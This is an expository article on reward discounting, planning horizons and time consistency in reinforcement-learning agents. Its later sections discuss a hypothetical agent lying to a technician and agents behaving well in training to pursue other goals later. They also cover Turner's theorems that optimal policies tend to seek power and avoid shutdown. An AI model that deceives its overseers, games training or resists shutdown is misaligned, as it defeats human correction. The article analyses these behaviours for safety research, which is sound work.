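# Discounting, planning horizon and time inconsistency in reinforcement-learning agents

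## How reinforcement-learning agents weigh future rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards and penalties how to act. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Most agents count a reward for less in this total the later it arrives. The rule that sets the weights is the agent's discount schedule, or discount function, and it influences how far into the future the agent plans. Some schedules also lead an agent to make a plan and then drop it when the time comes to carry it out, even though the agent has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. They studied it in people decades before computer scientists took it up, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

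In the standard setting, at each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows the steps to be any succession of decisions, from setting the voltages in a robot arm to deciding whether to go to graduate school, so a step need not last a fixed amount of time. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation or history.

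Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example small enough to solve by hand, with five cells in a column. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells and moves one cell up or down at each step. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Entering the top cell also ends the run but earns 0, and all other moves earn 0.

To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for a whole sequence of rewards. That number is the return, the weighted sum of future rewards, and the agent's task is to maximize it. Exponential discounting, which many authors call geometric discounting, multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A reward k steps away thus has weight γ^k, and the return from step t is

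Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward for the action at step t. The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a particular policy. Take γ = 0.9 in the column of cells. Under the policy "always move down", the lowest of the three inner cells has value 1, the middle one 0.9 and the highest 0.81. Under "always move up", all three have value 0.

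The agent's preferences depend on γ. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer down to up. At γ = 1, it has no reason to hurry, because the return is still 1 if it goes up one cell before walking down to the goal. At γ = 0.9, that detour is worth 0.73 and the direct route 0.9, so the agent takes the direct route.

The three values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 follow a pattern that holds for every problem of this kind. The return from now equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step: Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. For an agent that acts as well as possible, this becomes the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

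V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in that state, s′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over the states that might follow. A state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The sum for the highest inner cell is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An algorithm can find these values without adding up an infinite series, by starting from arbitrary guesses, replacing each guess with the right-hand side of the equation, and repeating until the values settle.

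This convenience depends on exponential discounting. The weight falls by the same factor γ at every step, so the return from the next step onward has the same form as the return from the current one. With other discount schedules, the factor changes with the delay. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) show in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the update rule and the best policy then depend on the time step as well as the state.

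### Why agents discount

One reason to discount is that the sum of rewards can be infinite when a process has no natural end. A policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 at every step both have infinite totals, so the agent cannot rank them by their totals. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the discounted sum is always finite. A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

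Discounting can also represent a process that may stop. If the process ends with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the agent does, then the probability that it lasts long enough to deliver a reward k steps away is γ^k. An agent that maximizes the total reward it expects to collect before the end therefore maximizes the exponentially discounted return. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) therefore classes discounted problems as finite and considers the usual label, "infinite horizon", a mistake. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give engine failure and someone shutting down a robot as examples of what could end the process. They add that a single γ may describe the danger badly when it depends on the state or on the agent's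 actions. A robot near a staircase is surely such a case.

The economic reason for discounting is that money in hand can earn interest, so the same sum is worth less if it comes later. Dewanto and Gallagher note that (1−γ)/γ can be read as an interest rate per step, which is about 1.01% at γ = 0.99. The discounting formula goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed what economists now call the discounted-utility model in 1937. As described in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), the model adds up a person's well-being in each future period, weighting the period k steps away by (1/(1+ρ))^k, where ρ is the person's discount rate. Setting γ = 1/(1+ρ) gives the reinforcement-learning formula.

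Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a discounted sum of utility, and he denied that the model had any bearing on welfare. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's article was mainly an attempt to measure utility, with discounting as a step toward that goal. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's later dominance largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. Its long use in economics is therefore weak evidence that exponential weights are right for people or machines.

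Discounting makes learning easier. Each round of Bellman updates multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most γ, so halving the error takes at most 7 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. A lower γ also makes the estimates less noisy, because it gives less weight to distant rewards, which depend on many chance events. But it also introduces bias, because the agent solves a somewhat different problem from the one its designers had in mind.

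Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish environments with inherent discounting, where γ represents a real interest rate or a real chance that the task ends, from environments where designers add γ as part of the solution method. In the second kind, the designers may actually want the highest average reward per step, and they tune γ until training works. A γ of 0.99 in a training script is therefore poor evidence of how much the designers wanted the agent to value future rewards.

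### The effective horizon

Under exponential discounting, the weights sum to 1/(1−γ). Practitioners use this number as the effective horizon, the number of steps within which most of the weight lies. It is also roughly how many steps a process lasts on average if it has a chance 1−γ of ending at each step. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use this convention to choose discount factors for their experiments: 0.5 gives a horizon of 2 steps, 0.75 gives 4, 0.875 gives 8, and 0.998 gives about 512. The horizon in clock time depends on how long each step takes. In Murphy's example, a system acts every tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds.

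Rewards beyond an agent's effective horizon still affect its choices, although the word "horizon" suggests a cutoff. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The weights from that point onwards add up to γ^100/(1−γ), and all the weights together add up to 1/(1−γ). Dividing the first sum by the second gives γ^100, so about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the horizon.

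Following the theorists Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, *AIXIjs* (2017) uses a more careful definition with an explicit cut-off. The ε-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which no more than a share ε of the weight remains. For exponential discounting, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives it as the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore has a horizon of 69 steps if half the weight may remain, 299 steps for 5% and 459 steps for 1%. These horizons do not depend on the size of the rewards, which also affects the break-even delay, the longest delay at which a given later reward still outweighs a given present sacrifice.

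A higher γ does not always make an agent more willing to pass up an immediate reward. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, the left branch of a fork gives a reward of 10 at once, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is therefore worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 8 at γ = 0.2, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9. Only the agent with γ = 0.5 goes right. The agent with γ = 0.2 goes left because it gives the 50 too little weight, and the agent with γ = 0.9 goes left because it gives the later loss nearly as much weight as the gain.

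### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward k steps away the weight 1/(1+κk), where the constant κ sets how steep the curve is. With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, falling quickly at first and then more slowly. Moghimi and colleagues describe this using the factor from one step to the next, which rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 by the tenth step. A common simplification, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, gives an immediate reward weight 1 and a reward k steps later weight βδ^k, with β and δ below 1, so only the present gets extra weight. The hyperbolic weights have no finite sum, so the first reason for discounting does not apply to them. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 fixes this.

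Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 at step 10 or a reward of 1.5 at step 11, and that it uses a sliding schedule, meaning that the weight on each reward depends only on its delay from the current step. The table gives the weighted value of each reward as the agent approaches them, with κ = 1 for the hyperbolic schedule and γ = 0.9 for the exponential one.

| Seen from | Hyperbolic: 1 at step 10 | Hyperbolic: 1.5 at step 11 | Exponential: 1 at step 10 | Exponential: 1.5 at step 11 |
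|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.349 | 0.471 |
| Step 5 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.590 | 0.797 |
| Step 8 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.810 | 1.094 |
| Step 9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 1.215 |
| Step 10 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.350 |

At step 0, the hyperbolic agent prefers to wait for the larger reward. At step 9 it is indifferent, and at step 10 it takes the smaller one, although the rewards have not changed and it has learned nothing new about them. Waiting one more step is worthwhile only if the later reward keeps more than two thirds of the earlier one's weight, and close to the present it does not. For the exponential agent, the ratio of the larger reward's discounted value to the smaller's is 1.5γ at every distance, so whichever reward it prefers at step 0 it still prefers at step 10. Lattimore and Hutter, extending earlier work by the economist Robert Strotz, proved that exponential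 discounting is the only sliding schedule that guarantees such consistency in every environment.

People show the same reversal. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Ainslie, a psychiatrist who works on self-control, says scores of experiments have found this pattern.

A hyperbolic curve can arise without any special preference for immediate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives one from uncertainty about risk. The process has a constant risk of ending, but the agent does not know the rate and assigns probabilities to many possible values. Averaging the survival probabilities over a suitable belief (a gamma distribution) gives the curve (β/(β+t))^α, where α and β describe the belief. For α = 1, this is the hyperbolic weight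 with κ = 1/β. But such an agent would have no reason to reverse its choice in the example above. Having survived to step 10, it would conclude that the risk is probably low, and its κ would fall from 1 to 1/11. The larger reward would then be worth 1.375 against 1, so the agent would wait. The reversal comes from restarting the clock at every step with the old κ, which ignores the evidence from having survived the first ten steps.

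An agent with such a schedule acts differently depending on whether it foresees the change. The agent at each step can be treated as a separate self with its own preferences. A naive agent plans as if its future selves will follow its present plan, so at step 0 it intends to wait for the reward of 1.5, but at step 10 it takes the reward of 1. A sophisticated agent predicts what its future selves will want and plans around it, so it would expect from the beginning to take the 1. An agent precommits when it restricts or changes its future self's options, like the recovering alcoholic in Lattimore and Hutter who pours the alcohol away in the morning, before the evening's temptation.

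## How far exponential discounting limits planning

Suppose an agent can take a reward of r now, or give it up and receive a larger reward R after k steps. Under exponential discounting the later reward has weight γ^k, so the agent waits if γ^k·R > r. Solving for k gives the break-even delay:

k* = ln(R/r) / (−ln γ)

The table gives k*, rounded to the nearest step, for three discount factors and three ratios of R to r.

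| Discount factor | Effective horizon | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 66 | 131 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 | 687 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,301 | 6,904 | 13,809 |

Every delay in the table is longer than the effective horizon in its row. When γ is close to 1, −ln γ is almost equal to 1−γ, so the break-even delay is roughly the effective horizon multiplied by ln(R/r). The break-even delay therefore matches the effective horizon when the later reward is about 2.7 times the earlier one. If the later reward is a million times larger, the agent will wait almost 14 effective horizons. For example, an agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, but it will give up 1 point now for a million points 1,300 steps from now.

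The break-even delay grows only with the logarithm of R/r, the ratio of the later reward to the earlier one. At γ = 0.99, each tenfold increase in R adds 229 steps, so the agent will wait 10,000 steps only if R is more than about 4 × 10^43 times r. Under hyperbolic discounting, the delay grows in proportion to the ratio. Changing γ has much more effect than changing the rewards. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies every break-even delay by ten. To get the same effect by changing the rewards, a designer would have to increase a ratio of 10 to ten billion.

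An agent that acts ten times a second takes 1,375 steps in a little over two minutes, while one that acts once a day needs almost four years.

### Bounded rewards and lasting streams

Stakes of a million to one need a wide range of rewards, which many theoretical models do not allow. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) assume in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the agent's reward at each step is between 0 and 1. They point out that rewards from k steps away onwards can then change the return by at most γ^k/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, all rewards from 1,000 steps away onwards are worth at most 0.0043 in total, so the agent would not give up a reward of 0.01 now for the best possible future after that point.

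When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent never gives up a full point now for a single later reward, because no single reward is larger than one point. It will give up half a point now for a full point up to about 69 steps later, and a thousandth of a point for a full point up to 687 steps later. The large ratios in the table are therefore possible only when the agent gives up little now.

At γ = 0.99, a stream of one point per step forever is worth 100 points when it starts. An agent will therefore give up one point now for such a stream even if it begins up to 458 steps later. This is the longest delay possible for a one-point sacrifice, because under the bound no stream can be worth more. It nearly equals the 1% horizon in the previous section, since the sacrifice is 1% of the stream's value when it starts.

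When an agent must choose between two reward streams that both last forever, the factor 1/(1−γ) appears in the value of each and cancels out of the comparison. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes a corridor in which the agent can stay at the start and collect a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps for nothing and then collect 1 at every step. The agent stays exactly when ε > γ^H. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, it walks if the corridor is 687 steps long and stays if it is 688. In the longer corridor, it forever collects a thousandth of the reward per step that it could have had by walking. Staying maximizes its discounted return, though most people would call it a mistake.

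### Near-ties

As r gets smaller, the break-even delay grows without limit. Suppose two actions lead to identical rewards for the next 5,000 steps, after which one of them yields an extra point. At γ = 0.99 that point is weighted by about 1.5 × 10^−22, but an agent that calculates perfectly still chooses the action that leads to it, because the rewards are otherwise the same.

Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1.5 × 10^−22 to a value near 1 leaves it unchanged. Errors in learned value estimates are much larger than these rounding errors. So in practice, chance settles some near-ties that very remote rewards would settle under the formula.

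The same errors can also make an agent choose wrongly when one option is far better in the long run. In Denis's corridor with ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and a length of 680 steps, staying is worth 0.100 and walking is worth 0.108, so the agent should walk. But the largest possible value in this problem is 100, and an error of 0.01% of that is enough to reverse the order. Denis concludes that choosing the right γ is not sufficient, because an agent whose return is within a small error of the best may still have a policy whose average reward per step is far from the best.

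### Resources that grow

So far, the later reward has had a fixed size. Suppose instead that the agent owns a resource that grows by a factor g at each step and can be turned into reward at any step. One unit kept for k steps has a discounted value of (gγ)^k. The agent spends the unit at once if gγ is below 1, but if gγ is above 1, the value rises with the delay and there is no break-even delay.

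At γ = 0.99, an agent does better to invest than to spend while its resources grow by more than about 1.01% per step. With growth of 2%, a unit invested for 1,000 steps is worth about as much as 17,000 units spent today. If this growth never stopped, the agent could always do better by waiting one more step, so no policy would be optimal, and an agent that always waited would never collect any reward. In reality growth slows down, and the agent should invest until the growth rate drops below 1.01%. An agent with a short effective horizon may therefore accumulate resources for a long time if they grow fast enough.

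Waiting is worthwhile only while the reward the agent can get from the resource grows fast enough to offset discounting, and this reward may grow more slowly than the resource itself. If the reward is the logarithm of the amount, for example, 2% growth adds the same small reward at each step, and the agent does best to spend after about 100 steps. A cap on rewards also limits waiting, because once the reward reaches the cap, further delay only reduces its discounted value. A resource worth 0.001 that grows by 2% per step reaches a cap of 1 after 349 steps. Seen from the start, it is then worth 0.03, thirty times what the agent would have got by spending it immediately.

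### Hard cut-offs

A designer could instead make the agent count the next 100 rewards in full and ignore everything after them. This agent would not give up a thousandth of a point for a million points at step 101, even if the million were certain. An agent with γ = 0.99, whose effective horizon is also 100 steps, would accept that trade.

Inside the window, however, the agent with the cut-off gives more weight to later rewards than the exponential agent does. It gives up 1 point now for 1.01 points at step 99, whereas the exponential agent does so only for at least 2.7. Describing both as agents with a 100-step horizon is therefore misleading. Only the cut-off guarantees that an agent will not act for the sake of remote outcomes, and an exponential agent has a cut-off only at γ = 0.

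### Policies that are optimal for every γ close to 1

In a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, making the agent more patient eventually stops changing what it should do. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that at least one policy, now called Blackwell-optimal, is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. For a fixed policy, the state values solve a set of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also such a ratio. Unless this difference is zero for every γ, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, and the two policies can switch order only at those values. Since there are finitely many policies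 and states, there is a γ below 1 beyond which no two policies switch order, so whichever policy is best there stays best as γ approaches 1.

The range of γ from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. For Denis's corridor, there are two segments, with the boundary at γ = ε^(1/H). If ε = 0.001, the boundary is 0.933 for a 100-step corridor and 0.993 for a 1,000-step one. Denis calls any γ below the boundary myopic. By this definition, γ = 0.99 is far-sighted in the 100-step corridor but myopic in the 1,000-step one, which also seems to me to fit ordinary usage.

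The best policy can change many times as γ increases. In the fork from the previous section, only the agent with an intermediate γ turned right. Grand-Clément and Petrik generalize this example. For any list of switching points between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which the best policy alternates between two policies at exactly those points. An agent that behaves the same way at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 may therefore behave differently at 0.95 or 0.999.

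A Blackwell-optimal policy also earns the highest possible average reward per step. But a policy with the highest average may not be Blackwell-optimal, because the rewards in any finite stretch of time do not affect the long-run average. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps and then acts perfectly has the same average as one that acts perfectly throughout, but only the second can be Blackwell-optimal.

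Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a value of γ that is always close enough to 1, given the number of states and the sizes of the numbers in the problem. For a problem with two states, no randomness, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, their formula gives an effective horizon of about 26 million steps, far more than the problem needs. Some larger problems do need very long horizons. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) tighten the guarantees and review known hard cases in which the effective horizon must be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps for n states, or around a million steps for 60 states. Theorists constructed these worst cases deliberately, so they provide little information about typical tasks, but they show that no single γ is safe for all problems.

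In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They discounted that reward once for each token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning before the answer. They proved that a Blackwell-optimal policy in this setting, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, maximizes the chance of a correct answer and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful reasoning.

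On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average answer shrank from 218 to 170 tokens for Qwen2.5 7B and from 125 to 109 for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the result depends on a careful choice of γ. For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues tried several values and, among those that matched the training accuracy of the undiscounted run, chose the one with the shortest answers. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

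The break-even formula shows that even slight discounting can favour shorter, less accurate answers. Suppose a model can save 50 tokens by accepting a fall in accuracy from 91% to 90%. Doing so increases its discounted return if γ^50 is less than 90/91, or γ is below about 0.9998. A discount factor of 0.999 would therefore favour the less accurate answers.

### Trading present misconduct against future misconduct

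Designers might try to stop an agent from lying by taking away one point each time it lies. The agent loses nothing when others lie, so it has no reason to lie to make them more honest. But the penalties for its own lies add up over time, so it can have a reason to lie now if doing so prevents more of its own lies later.

Suppose an agent could lie now to stop a technician from making a faulty change that would cause it to lie five times in a single later conversation. If that conversation is k steps away, the five lies have a total weight of 5γ^k, and the lie now has a weight of 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent lies now if the conversation is at most 160 steps away. The limit is 15 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 1,609 at γ = 0.999. If the lie now would instead prevent one lie at every step from step k onward, the limit at γ = 0.99 rises to 458 steps.

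Raising the penalty does not stop the agent from lying now to prevent later lies. If the penalty per lie is 1,000 points instead of 1, the penalties for lying now and for lying later grow by the same factor, so the agent makes the same choice. The designers wanted to prohibit lying but gave the agent a quantity to minimize. They could get closer to a prohibition by using γ = 0 for the penalty alone, so that at each step the agent counts only the lie it is about to tell. It would then never lie to prevent later lies, although a large enough reward could still lead it to lie. However, its preferences would be inconsistent over time, because it would ignore the penalty for a later lie when planning but count it when about to tell that lie.

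### Short horizons as a safety measure

Some researchers have hoped that agents with short horizons would be safer, because many dangerous strategies involve a sacrifice now for a gain later. For example, an agent might behave well during training so that it can pursue other goals once people trust it. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and a co-author examine agents with "a time discount rate of zero" (meaning γ = 0), which they call time-limited myopic. One such agent might imitate a human at each moment, but it would never imitate the human poorly now to make imitation easier later, for instance by giving the human a simple plan to follow.

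Their test case is a button that gives the agent +1 in the current episode (one full run of the task) and −10 in the next. An agent that leaves the button alone gives up reward now for more reward later. This is the pattern they worry about in deception, so they want an agent that reliably presses the button.

Mild discounting does not produce such an agent. With stakes of 10 to 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 that counts rewards across episodes leaves the button alone whenever the loss is less than 229 steps away. To make an agent refuse a ten-step wait at stakes of a million to one, a designer would have to lower γ to about 0.25, and even then near-ties and fast-growing resources could give the agent a reason to plan further ahead. At γ = 0.99, discounting does rule out plans that sacrifice reward now for a gain that comes only after 10,000 steps, at any realistic stakes. But the agent may still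 choose plans that bring rewards along the way or within a few hundred steps.

Extreme discounting limits planning more reliably, but it makes the agent much less useful. With γ = 0, as in the column of cells, an agent has no reason to walk towards a goal two steps away. Designers can compensate by rewarding each good step directly, but then they have to know which steps are good, which for difficult tasks is often what they wanted the agent to find out.

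Hubinger and his co-author also argue that even an agent with γ = 0 may choose not to press the button. If the agent reasons the same way in every episode, it can treat its current choice as evidence of its previous one. Pressing suggests that it also pressed last time, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9, while not pressing suggests a total of 0. This is a form of superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. An agent that considers only what its action causes would reject the argument, because its action cannot change the previous episode.

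An agent's uncertainty about what time it is can have a similar effect. Suppose the button takes 10 points from every agent that exists after step 1,000. An agent that cares only about the present still expects to lose more than it gains by pressing if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed. The essay applies this to an agent that cannot tell whether it is still in training or already in use.

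In a third case, one button gives the agent +1 and ends the environment, while another takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode. The present agent might press the second button, even though it seems to have no reason to, if it suspects that it is a simulation run by its past self to decide whether it should exist. It would press the button to pass that test. Counterfactual mugging is a related puzzle in philosophy.

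These three objections depend on the agent making decisions in an unusual way or having unusual beliefs about its situation, and the essay suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that would ignore such considerations. A simpler objection seems harder to escape. Myopia limits when an agent's goals apply but not what they are, so an agent could have the myopic goal of not pressing the button. In fact, every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Hubinger and his co-author think the most contrived of these goals are unlikely to arise in practice. They also stress that training an agent on immediate rewards need not make it think only about the immediate future.

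### How power-seeking depends on γ

A more patient agent may have more reason to gain influence over its environment, since influence is useful for many later purposes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems about finite decision problems. They define a state's power as the return an optimal agent can expect from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. They exclude the state's own reward and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. They say one action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with more power on average.

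In a small example, an agent can either enter room A and stay there forever, or enter a hallway and then room B or C, where it also stays forever. The reward in each of the four places is a random number between 0 and 1. Entering the hallway is the better choice with probability 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards in room A and the hallway, so the probability is 1/2. As γ approaches 1, only the final room matters, and the probability approaches 2/3 because two of the three rooms are beyond the hallway. At γ = 0.9, an ordinary discount factor, the probability is already 0.65, which is most of the increase from 1/2 to 2/3.

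Some of the theorems hold for every γ. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with only the names of the states changed, then the first action tends to be optimal at least as often. Here "tends" means that, among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the required symmetry. Even the hallway example lacks it, because the agent reaches rooms B and C one step later than room A.

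Their broader theorem ignores such delays and covers only γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step. Such agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more possible long-run behaviors. Shutdown offers only one, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

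Part of this result also holds for discount factors below 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks power at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left to later work the proof that such actions also tend to be optimal at these values of γ, and they only conjectured that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Blackwell's theorem guarantees a threshold for each reward function, but the threshold differs from one reward function to the next. In Denis's corridor, it approaches 1 as the reward for staying approaches the reward at the far end, so no single γ below 1 is high enough for all reward functions.

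The incentive to seek power remains at lower values of γ, but the kind of power worth having can change. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that optimal policies with a low γ might tend to gather short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal policies might tend to gather long-term power. An agent with a low γ might prefer a position with many options at the next step, even if all of them lead to the same dead end.

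All these results concern optimal policies, but a trained agent may be far from optimal or may not pursue its reward at all. Turner has since criticized how people use the results. The essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* presents the theorems informally. In a May 2023 note at the top, he calls the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. His follow-up work drops the assumption that the agent is optimal.

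## Which discount schedules keep an agent's plans stable

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied people who plan their future consumption and can revise the plan at any moment. He proved that for any sliding schedule other than the exponential one, the best plan changes over time in some environment, even though the person learns nothing new.

Strotz's result does not cover agents whose discount weights change with age. Children plan a few months ahead while adults think about retirement, and a designer might want a program to look further ahead as it gains experience. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weights change with age and worked out exactly which schedules keep an agent's plans stable.

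### The discount matrix

Number the steps of the agent's life 1, 2, 3 and so on, and call the number of the current step its age. Let d^k_t be the weight that the agent gives at age k to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter arrange these weights in an infinite table, the discount matrix, with one column for each age. Only the entries with t ≥ k matter, because the agent can no longer affect earlier rewards. At age k, the agent tries to maximize the expected value of

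V_k = d^k_k·r_k + d^k_{k+1}·r_{k+1} + d^k_{k+2}·r_{k+2} + …

A discount schedule is time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent's selves at all ages agree on which policies are best for the remaining steps. Disagreement in even one environment makes the schedule inconsistent, so an agent with an inconsistent schedule may still never change its plans in the environment where it operates.

The theorem is short. A schedule is time-consistent exactly when, for every age k, there is a positive number α_k such that

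d^k_t = α_k·d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

To keep its plans stable, an agent can multiply all its remaining discount weights by a common factor as it ages, but it can't change the ratios between them. The table shows whether two sliding schedules meet this condition.

| Weight on a reward at step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic (κ = 1), at age 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Hyperbolic (κ = 1), at age 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
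| Age 2 divided by age 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Exponential (γ = 0.9), at age 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Exponential (γ = 0.9), at age 2 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Age 2 divided by age 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Between age 1 and age 2, the exponential schedule increases every weight by 11%, while the hyperbolic schedule doubles the weight on step 2 but increases the weight on step 5 by only 25%. Under the hyperbolic schedule, the nearest reward therefore gains weight relative to all the others.

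The theorem covers environments in which outcomes may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far, provided the agent has finitely many actions and observations and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a schedule's weights have no finite sum, the theorem covers only environments in which the discounted reward still available shrinks to zero over time.

### The proof

Proportional discount weights are enough to keep an agent's plans stable. Suppose the weights at age k are a positive number α_k times the weights at age 1. Then the value of every policy at age k is α_k times the value that the age-1 weights would give it. Multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change their order, so the agent chooses the same policies at both ages.

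For the other direction, suppose that the weights at age k are not proportional to those at age 1. One self may give some step a positive weight while the other gives it zero. If the agent can then choose between a reward of 1 at that step and no reward, the first self wants the reward and the other is indifferent, so they disagree about which policies are best.

If there is no such step, there must be two steps t₁ and t₂, neither earlier than k, whose weights have a different ratio at the two ages. Suppose the agent chooses at step k between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. The agent's self at each age prefers the reward at t₂ if its weight on t₂ divided by its weight on t₁ is more than r. Lattimore and Hutter set r halfway between the two selves' ratios, so one self prefers the reward at t₁ and the other the reward at t₂. If this makes r larger than 1, dividing both rewards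 by r brings them back into the permitted range.

Suppose an agent with a hyperbolic schedule and κ = 1 must choose between a reward of 0.70 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 11. At age 1, the weights on these steps are 1/10 and 1/11, so the later reward is worth as much as 0.91 at step 10, and the agent plans to wait. At age 10, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the later reward is worth only as much as 0.5 at step 10, and the agent takes the 0.70 instead.

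The environment in this proof is a single choice between two dated rewards, so inconsistency does not require a contrived environment. But the agent changes its plan only if r lies between the two ratios. If the weights are almost proportional, few pairs of rewards will cause a change. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent with a nearly consistent schedule loses little reward.

In their 2011 proof, they instead choose the two rewards so that the self of age 1 is indifferent between them. If the schedule is consistent, the self of age k must be indifferent too, which is possible only if its two weights have the same ratio as those of the self of age 1. Repeating the argument for overlapping pairs of steps shows that one factor α_k fits all the weights.

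Strotz's result follows from the theorem. Under a sliding schedule, the agent at age 2 gives step t+1 the weight that it gave step t at age 1, so d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t. By the theorem, d^2_{t+1} = α_2·d^1_{t+1}. Each weight at age 1 is therefore 1/α_2 times the one before it, so the weights are exponential with γ = 1/α_2. The case γ = 1, which means no discounting, also qualifies. An agent with γ = 0 fails the definition, but only because it is indifferent today to rewards that it will care about tomorrow, so it has no plan to abandon.

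### Consistency without exponential weights

A designer can build a time-consistent schedule by choosing any list of weights for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never changing it. Each weight belongs to a particular step, however far away that step is when the agent makes its decision. Every consistent schedule has this form, apart from scaling that does not affect the agent's choices.

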